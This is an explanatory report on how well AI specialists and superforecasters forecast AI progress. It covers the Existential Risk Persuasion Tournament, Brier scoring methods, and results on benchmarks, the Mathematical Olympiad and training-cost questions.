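# How accurately AI specialists and superforecasters have predicted AI progress

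## Who is compared and how forecasts are scored

Most forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come from specialists who work on it in research, industry, safety or policy. They know the subject, but most of them have no public record of scored predictions. Superforecasters usually lack expertise in AI, but researchers chose them because they had beaten thousands of other volunteers at predicting events a few months ahead, mostly in politics and economics. Since 2022, several tournaments and panels have put the same questions about AI to both groups. Some of those questions now have answers, which makes it possible to check whose forecasts came closer when the groups disagreed.

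In this report, a generalist is a skilled forecaster without specialist knowledge of the subject. Superforecasters are the main example. A domain expert is someone chosen for their knowledge of the subject, such as an AI specialist for questions about AI. The criteria for who counts as an expert differ considerably between studies.

### Where superforecasters come from

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament among five research teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who gave probabilities for world events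 and could revise them as often as they liked. The first superforecasters were the top 2% after the first year, 60 people, whom the project put into five teams of 12.

In the second year, superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. On the project's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, their forecasts from a question's first week averaged 0.25, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they later slid back towards the average, as they should have if luck had put them at the top. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports slightly less stability, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Some of their lead may also have come from working in elite teams and knowing that they were elite. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock,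 Mellers and colleagues, 2014) left open how well they would have done without the label.

Hardly any of the competition's questions concerned the pace of a technology. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues list questions such as whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by the end of September 2011, whether oil futures would pass $115, and whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012. The time allowed ranged from 1 to 549 days, with a mean of 114.

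That gives several reasons to doubt that the skill carries over to AI. Forecasts about AI often have to reach years ahead, where nobody had tested these people. Superforecasters also owed part of their accuracy to revision. In the second year they made 5.4 forecasts per question on average, while the other groups made about 1.3 to 1.5, and a single forecast made in 2022 about the state of AI in 2025 leaves no room for that. Then there is the matter of change itself. One of the project's training modules warned against overpredicting it, which is sound advice on whether a dictator will fall by September and more doubtful advice on a quantity that doubles every year. (Even in geopolitics, Tetlock and colleagues found, reacting too little to news did more harm than reacting too much.)

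Kokotajlo thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills. The tournament's questions were varied, and people who did well on some tended to do well on others. But Kokotajlo grants that the evidence doesn't directly cover events ten or twenty years away. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected the most useful forecasters of catastrophic risk to be short-range updaters rather than long-range visionaries, and they treated the right mix of generalists and specialists as an open problem.

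### Top forecasters against subject experts before the AI tournaments

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of every study its authors could find, found only thin evidence for the widespread belief that superforecasters beat experts. (The first two names are forum handles; Arb is a research consultancy.) The "dilettantes" in Tetlock's 2005 book, which is often taken to show that clever generalists match specialists, were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area. The book drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. Of the studies comparing forecasters with experts, the one the reviewers rated best found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage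 was about 3%.

The most famous claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified material. A figure of about 30% first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius in November 2013. *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, repeats it. The study usually cited for the claim, by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, did not test it.

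Goldstein compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining poll forecasts, in which people state their probabilities directly. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the former as a market on a classified network where some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts by trading in points. The market price served as the group's probability. The project's formula was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions. But it drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and it gave more weight to people with good records, which the market could not do in the same way. When the project's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the intelligence analysts, which suggests that much of the gap came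 from the pooling method. It is also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, have since acknowledged that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study. As indirect evidence, they note that in the following year a market of superforecasters did about as well as the pooling formula, which had beaten the analysts' market the year before. This is suggestive, but it compares different years and methods.

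One group of researchers thought expertise might help in forecasting machine learning. They argued that predicting how a model's abilities grow with its size requires understanding the subject, but they were only 40% confident of this. So when the first large comparison on AI began in June 2022, there was no strong reason to expect either AI specialists or superforecasters to be more accurate.

### The Brier score

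A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance is not simply wrong if the event happens. The usual way to measure how far off the forecast was is the Brier score, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, write for a yes-or-no question as

(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average the result over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

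Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 25%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, both worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.06, and the first forecaster would have done slightly better. Over many such questions, the 25% forecaster scores better if more than 17.5% of the events happen, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence about who is better calibrated. Judging that takes many questions, ideally ones whose answers do not all depend on the same trend.

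Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe rather than exaggerate or understate it. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, their expected score for stating f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

The Good Judgment Project used an older version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, the 10% forecaster above would score 1.62. Halving scores from the older version makes them comparable with scores from the newer one.

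### From percentiles to a probability

Many AI questions ask for a quantity or a date. For these, organisers often ask for percentiles, which are the values the forecaster thinks the answer has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, a forecaster predicting the best AI score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) might answer 40, 50, 60, 70 and 85 points out of 100. If the result is 80, it falls between the forecaster's 75th and 95th percentiles.

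A score of 80 is two-thirds of the way from 70 (the forecaster's 75th percentile) to 85 (the 95th). The simplest assumption is that the probability is spread evenly between those two points. The forecaster then put 75% plus two-thirds of 20%, or about 88%, on scores below 80, and about 12% on scores of 80 or more. Putting that 12% into the Brier formula gives 0.78.

They can also divide the scale into ranges and measure how much probability the forecaster gave to the range that contains the result. That figure depends heavily on the choice of range. The same forecaster put 13% on scores from 75 to 85, but only 5% on scores from 78 to 82. This measure is therefore most useful for comparing people on the same question with the same ranges, and much less useful for comparing different questions. Results beyond the last percentile are even harder to score. This forecaster put 5% above 85 points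 without indicating where, so the analyst has to assume how that 5% is distributed.

### Why a group's median usually beats its members

Comparisons between specialists and superforecasters mostly use each group's median forecast, which is the middle one when the forecasts are put in order. If five people predict benchmark scores of 35, 50, 58, 70 and 90, and the actual score is 60, their forecasts miss by about 15 points on average. The median, 58, misses by only 2 because some guesses were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled. Replacing the extreme guess of 90 with 71 would not change the median.

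The size of the gain can be considerable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022, taking medians improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

But errors cancel only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If the five had said 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, the median would have missed by 20 points, as much as the average member, and two of the five would have been closer. Taking the median doesn't correct a mistake that the whole group shares, and a shared mistake is a real possibility with a fast-moving technology.

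Both groups' forecasts also have to be pooled by the same method. Tetlock and colleagues credited better statistical pooling with a 35% improvement over plain averaging, and training and teamwork with about 10% each. Using a better pooling method for one group could easily make it look more accurate than the other, even if its forecasters were no better.

### The two mechanical baselines

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because some questions are much easier than others. If someone answers 10% to each of ten questions about whether a rare disaster will strike this year, and none does, they score 0.01. That is close to a perfect score of 0, but a rule that always predicts that nothing will happen would score 0 without any skill.

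The no-change forecast for a quantity is its latest known value. Trend extrapolation predicts that the quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 40 to 50 points last year. For two years ahead, the no-change forecast is 50 and trend extrapolation gives 70. If the score turns out to be 72, a forecaster who predicted 62 was more accurate than the no-change forecast but less accurate than trend extrapolation.

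People lose to such rules surprisingly often. Kokotajlo notes that simple trend extrapolation beat all the human experts in Tetlock's 2005 study, and in XPT individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline. Comparing two groups' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether either had much foresight.

Extrapolating a trend involves a choice that is easy to miss, and for AI it makes a large difference. A quantity that went from 100 to 200 last year will reach 400 in two more years if it keeps adding the same amount, and 800 if it keeps doubling. Both count as continuing at the recent rate. An analyst who picks between them after seeing the result can make almost any forecaster look too cautious or too bold.

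## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) mainly to learn how likely experts and superforecasters thought a global catastrophe was, and whether either group could persuade the other. The organisers asked about 2024 and 2030 as well as 2050 and 2100, so that they could later check whether people who were right about the near future were also right about the distant one. Once the outcomes of the first shorter-range questions were known, XPT could also be used to test AI forecasting.

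### Who took part

Of the XPT's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of FRI's web pages, including *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap the two figures, but the tournament's working paper gives 80 experts, and the response counts are consistent with that. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports AI risk forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

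In spring 2022 the organisers published a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, for people who had studied existential risks (threats of human extinction or something comparably bad). Applicants could have studied these risks "formally or informally", but had to be able to spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The organisers also contacted organisations working on existential risks, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. They recruited 32 AI specialists, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and 9 in climate.

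The XPT's experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the 80 experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. People who enter the field because they worry about how powerful AI will become may well expect faster progress than their colleagues do. Even if the XPT's specialists turn out to be right about a fast-moving benchmark, an average machine-learning researcher might not have been.

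### Debate and payment

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after further discussion everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

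In the call for participants, the organisers promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also offered prizes for good written arguments. Nobody will know for decades whether forecasts about 2100 were accurate, so for years after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% might guess that the typical superforecaster will say 1% and the typical expert 4%, and their score depends on how close those two guesses are.

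Reciprocal scoring is meant to make forecasters think carefully by having them predict what other careful people will conclude. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to this method and found them as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes. Both groups did better than a control group. But the researchers could check the answers in that comparison, and nobody knows whether the method works as well for events 80 years away.

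In the XPT, superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar attributes the whole advantage to their being better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known what the others would say.

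Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so neither group could revise its answers in response to ChatGPT or later developments.

### What the tournament asked about AI

XPT had 59 questions, or 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's later count, which apparently treats each date in a question separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had answers, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those 38 also cover renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The main AI questions were these:

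| Question | When the answer comes |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | By mid-2025 |
| Year in which AI first wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 |
| Spending on computing for the largest AI experiment | End of 2024; also 2030 and 2050 |
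| Lowest price of one gigaflops (a billion calculations a second) on a widely used processor | End of 2024; also 2030 and 2050 |
| Gain in training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, since the AlexNet model of 2012 | End of 2024; also 2030 |
| Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Date of the first publicly known "advanced AI" | When it appears; FRI plans to review it in 2030 |
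| US spending on computer research, labour-force participation in OECD countries, and the share of US GDP from software and information services | 2030 |
| Whether AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, other questions were about when an AI-written book would become a *New York Times* bestseller and whether the public would see AI as good or bad.

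Even the questions about the end of 2024 required forecasts 26 months ahead, about eight months further than the longest-range question used to identify the superforecasters.

The "advanced AI" question has four criteria, all of which a single system must meet. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges actively try to tell it from a human. It must answer questions well across many fields and solve programming problems of the kind companies set in job interviews. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060, and the median AI specialist in 2046. The median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that it would arrive by 2035, and the median specialist gave the same chance for 2029.

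The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise worry about AI that outperforms people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, and asking forecasters whether Bostrom will say it exists avoids having to define it. But the answer then depends on his judgement and his willingness to announce it.

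### Which experts, and how many

Reports on XPT use "expert" for different groups of people. For AI risk, "domain experts" are the AI specialists, but for the risk of extinction from any cause, they are all 80 experts, including the climate and nuclear specialists. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares XPT's answers with a model of AI timelines, uses "XPT expert" for every kind of expert because so few AI specialists had answered the questions on spending and efficiency. About a third of the experts in that comparison specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

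The number of respondents also varied widely between questions. Almost all the AI specialists gave a forecast of AI risk, but only five gave one for AGI. The medians below come from Hadshar's posts, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 9% (5) | 3% (12–15) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) | 45.5% (12–15) |
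| First "advanced AI" | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) | 2046 (23–24) |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) | not given |

The Forecasting Research Institute highlights the contrast between 1% and 9% on AGI by 2030 as one to watch. The 9% is the median of five specialists' answers, so it is one person's forecast. Whatever Bostrom says about AGI by 2030, the result will provide very little evidence about AI specialists in general. The 2050 figures seem more reliable because the larger group of experts gave nearly the same answer as the five specialists.

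### The gap on extinction

XPT became known for its estimates of extinction risk. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100 the medians were 12% and 2.13%. (The figures of 6% and 1%, which people sometimes quote as estimates for AI, are for extinction from all causes together.)

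Participants mainly debated whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive soon enough and whether it would have a way to kill everyone. People with low estimates doubted that AI would keep improving just because developers made models larger, and pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions about advanced AI. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. People with high estimates pointed to rapid recent progress and to the many ways a capable system might kill people, such as engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and some argued that it would only have to succeed once.

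The gap mattered to people deciding how much to spend on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, awarded FRI $75,000 for the study and called it "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". If superforecasters were right, the specialists such funders listened to were overestimating the danger several times over.

A follow-up survey gives reason not to rely heavily on either group's figures. After the tournament, FRI asked the participants, without paying them for accuracy, how likely it was that world output would in some year be more than 15% above its previous peak. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of this happening by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. The AI specialists gave 15% and 5%. As Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, these forecasts are inconsistent, because an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2100 than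 by 2070. The specialists' forecasts were more inconsistent than the superforecasters', though only 23 specialists replied.

Wording may matter even more for very small probabilities. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that when FRI asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

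### Why so few people changed their minds

After months of discussion, with money offered for persuading others, the superforecasters and AI specialists still disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The spread of the superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the specialists' answers grew by 35%. Only nine specialists answered, so one or two people could account for that growth.

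In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they think people searched for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which is fairly good evidence of bias. They also note that these people made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts.

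Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the FRI announcement, one described working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Many experts also left early. A reader of the working paper put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so superforecasters in merged groups may have had few specialists left to argue with.

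Better debate doesn't seem to be enough to bring the two sides together. FRI later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director said that they each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

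The participants didn't expect forecasts of the speed of AI progress to settle much of their argument, though such forecasts look like the natural way to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much the answers to various shorter-range questions would shift their views. On average, they expected even the most useful question to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

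In the XPT, too, the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, although AI specialists tended to expect particular milestones somewhat sooner than others. When people who disagree about extinction make similar predictions for 2024, the 2024 results are weak evidence of who is right about 2100, but they can still help identify who better understood how fast AI was improving.

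## Benchmark and Mathematical Olympiad forecasts of 2022 against the results

Four of the XPT questions that now have answers were about what AI would be able to do. Three asked for the best score on a benchmark, and the fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI beat both groups' expectations on all four, and the AI specialists were closer each time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the actual outcome:

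| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters, but their probabilities were still far too low. On average, they gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, two and a half times what the superforecasters gave. They gave the Olympiad outcome less than 10%.

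### MATH

MATH is a benchmark of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematics students in the United States. A model has to work out each answer without a list of options. When researchers published the benchmark in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. According to *Language models surprised us*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, accuracy was rising so slowly with model size that the benchmark's designers thought much progress would require better algorithms.

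Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. Those scores may have made the problems look harder than they were, because the students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. One reader of the post went through the problems and thought that many, perhaps most, only required applying a standard method.

On 29 June 2022, Google's language model Minerva scored 50% on the MATH benchmark. The best published score before then was about 7%, though there was an unpublished result of around 20%. XPT participants were making their first forecasts at about this time, and fewer of the superforecasters than of the specialists seem to have known about the result. In their first forecasts for 2024, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, while the specialists' first forecasts were much higher.

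The superforecasters may not have heard of Minerva, or may not have had time to look into it. Some of the specialists' early lead therefore probably came from knowing the latest result rather than from better foresight. But the superforecasters had until the end of October to catch up, and although they raised their forecasts a great deal, the specialists' forecasts were still closer to the results.

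The specialists' final median for 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%. *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021) put a similar question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, which recorded a best score of 94.8%, just under that 95% mark. The specialists' median was about 15 points too low, and the best model got about one problem in twenty wrong rather than the one in five they expected.

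A straight-line extrapolation would have come closer. The best score rose by 43 points between January 2021 and the end of June 2022, or about 2.5 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 100% in early 2024, a miss of only about five points. But nearly all of that rise came from the Minerva paper. The day before it appeared, the best published score was flat, and the same method would have predicted that AI would still be solving 7% of the problems in 2024. A forecaster in the summer of 2022 therefore had good reason to distrust both extrapolations.

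The result also depends on whether a model may run code. In August 2023 a paper reported that a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 solved 84.3% of the problems when it could write and run code. If that counts, AI passed the specialists' median forecast for 2024 before that year began. One of the benchmark's creators objected that the original contests forbid calculators. With code, a model can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which shows little about its mathematical ability.

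### MMLU

MMLU tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects, using multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Guessing scores about 25%, and most models did little better when the benchmark appeared in September 2020. The best model, GPT-3, scored 44%. Planned Obsolescence gives 68% as the best score in June 2022. It puts expert level at 89.8%, the score of someone who matched the top 5% of human test-takers in every subject.

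For 2024, the superforecasters gave a score above 90% only about a 5% chance, while the specialists thought it more likely. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed, and scored 86.4%. That was most of the way from 68% to 90%, with at least a year of the forecast period left.

The groups differed most in relative terms on this benchmark, where the specialists gave the outcome about three and a half times as much probability. Some of that difference may reflect how much each group knew about unreleased models. One XPT participant later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. So a model that scored far above 68% seems to have existed while others were still forecasting from public information.

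That participant acted honourably, and there is no evidence that anyone else used inside information. But specialists who work near the leading companies can pick up weaker hints without breaking any confidence, such as that the next model is large or that colleagues are impressed by it. A superforecaster working from published papers would have had to guess how far ahead the laboratories were.

### QuALITY

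QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions that require understanding much of a passage several thousand words long. This was difficult in 2022 partly because many language models could not process that much text at once.

The best score was again higher than the participants had expected, but this was the smallest surprise of the four. The specialists gave the outcome a 43.5% probability and the superforecasters 20.1%. Taken alone, 43.5% is a good result unless the range of scores that counts as right is very wide, because a sensible forecaster who is unsure about a benchmark will spread their probability over many possible scores.

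### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for high-school students. Contestants get six problems, each worth up to seven points, and must write full proofs. This makes it a much harder test than MATH, where only the final answer counts.

XPT participants forecast the year in which AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Shortly before the 2025 competition in mid-July, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that no AI system had yet reached a gold-level score. Google and OpenAI then announced that their experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points, according to the company's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

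The Forecasting Research Institute accepted a gold-level performance as meeting the question's terms, although the models won no medals, since the competition is for students. OpenAI's model was a research prototype, and the company said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A question that required a publicly available system would have stayed open longer.

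The date also depended on luck in which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five correct solutions were just enough for gold. Those five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any an AI system had solved. If two problems had been as hard as the sixth, both companies would probably have missed gold, and the forecasters would have looked more accurate for at least another year.

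That is a modest defence of the forecasts. By July 2025, less than three years after the tournament closed, AI was good enough that whether it won gold depended on which problems were chosen. Both groups had thought a gold so soon was very unlikely. AI has since gone far beyond all four tests, and by late 2026 it had proved conjectures that professional mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

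### How to read the probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives these probabilities but not the formula used to calculate them. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, XPT asked for percentiles on at least some of its AI questions. The MATH forecast shows how much the probabilities depend on the way analysts convert those percentiles.

The specialists' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so they put 45% of their probability between those two scores. Spread evenly over the 15 points, that is 3% per point. The chance of a score of at least 90% is then 20%, which is 15% for scores between 90% and 95% plus 5% for scores above 95%. The chance of a score of at least 94.8% is 5.6%. These estimates would be somewhat more exact if they also used the specialists' 75th percentile.

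The reported figure is 21.4%, much closer to the first of these. The analysts may have measured the probability of a range that started some way below the final score, or used an earlier cut-off date, when the record was lower. Or they may have averaged the specialists' individual probabilities, which gives unusually high forecasts more influence than they have on the group's median percentiles. Whatever the reason, 21.4% is not the chance that the specialists' median forecast gave to a score of 94.8% or more.

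The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is also uncertain because it is below their earliest percentile, the 5th. If the analysts worked from the group's percentiles, gold came before the date at that percentile, and the figure depends on how the analysts spread the first 5% of probability over the years. The specialists' 8.6% is less sensitive to this because it falls between their 5th and 25th percentiles.

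These problems affect the individual figures more than the comparison between the groups. If the analysts treated both groups the same way, the specialists' lead on each question should be real, even if its exact size is wrong. But the specialists' figure may be higher on QuALITY than on MATH only because a wider range of scores counted as right.

A well-calibrated forecaster can also give the actual outcome a low probability. Someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will give 10% to whichever one turns out to be right. The evidence against the XPT forecasters is that AI did better than they expected all four times. If their errors had been unrelated, some results should have fallen below their forecasts. But all four results depended heavily on progress in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single result.

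The Olympiad forecasts can be given Brier scores by treating the question as whether AI would win gold by the end of July 2025. The specialists score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The specialists gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability but scored only slightly better, because both groups were confident it would not happen.

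If as few specialists answered these four questions as answered the ones about AGI and advanced AI, one or two well-informed people could have moved the group's forecast considerably.

### Why participants expected slow or fast progress

In their written reasoning on MATH, one participant rightly took the results of an earlier contest as a warning against underestimating future progress. Forecasters in that contest, run by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

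Most of the other published reasoning comes from XPT's longer-range AI questions, such as when advanced AI would arrive, but it still shows how participants thought about the speed of progress. In the team summaries that Hadshar collected, people who expected fast progress pointed to the improvement in language models from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and to rumours about GPT-4. They also noted that researchers had kept reaching milestones earlier than expected. Some mentioned that other forecasters had recently brought their dates forward, as on Metaculus, where the expected date of a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022.

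People who expected slower progress thought this gave too much weight to a couple of exciting years. In the about 75 years that AI had existed as an idea, many optimistic predictions had failed because forecasters overlooked obstacles. These participants also cited experts who believed that deep learning, the method behind current language models, had basic limits that more data and computing power could not remove. On that view, AGI would need a new breakthrough, and some team members thought it would need a better understanding of how human minds work.

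Those arguments may be right about AGI, but they give little reason to expect a low score on MATH or MMLU. A model can do very well on exam questions without being able to do everything a person can. The failed predictions of the past 75 years were mostly about machines with general intelligence, while recent forecasts of benchmark scores had often been too low. One team quoted by Hadshar made this distinction itself, saying that AI for particular domains had been progressing "much more rapidly than many expert predictions", but that this was not the same as AGI.

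Participants therefore had the relevant evidence, and some recognized what it implied. Another team's summary included a warning that most of the team might be drastically underestimating how far AI would advance in the near future.

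## Training cost, chip price and efficiency forecasts of 2022 against the results

AI models improve partly because developers use more computing to train them. The XPT's organisers asked how much money would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment, how cheap computing would become, and how much less of it a fixed training task would need. The first answers to all three questions were due at the end of 2024.

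AI experts and superforecasters both expected far too little spending on training, though the experts came somewhat closer. Many forecasters started from an outdated table and predicted computing prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available in 2022. Which group looks more accurate on training efficiency could depend on whether the forecasts are compared with an old table or with actual progress.

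The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 38 scored questions gives no results for these three, so this comparison relies on outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. Only five to seven AI specialists answered each question, too few to show much about them as a group. The expert figures below therefore include experts of every kind (14 to 21 people) and are compared with those of 31 or 32 superforecasters.

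### Spending on the largest experiment

The median superforecaster expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computing, while the median expert expected $60 million. The superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million, so they thought a cost above $70 million very unlikely.

OpenAI had probably spent more than the superforecasters' 2024 forecast of $35 million on training GPT-4 before the tournament ended. Epoch AI's estimates of what it cost to train the model in 2022 include $43 million and $50 million. Hadshar points out that if the higher estimate is right, the forecast was already too low when the superforecasters submitted it. They couldn't have looked up the cost, because OpenAI had not disclosed it, so part of their error was probably in estimating what OpenAI was already spending.

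By the end of 2024 the gap was much wider. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $50 million in August 2022 would grow to about $465 million by the end of 2024, and even at 34% a year it would reach about $100 million. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. All three figures for 2024 are above both groups' medians and the superforecasters' 95th percentile, though none is a measurement of the largest run.

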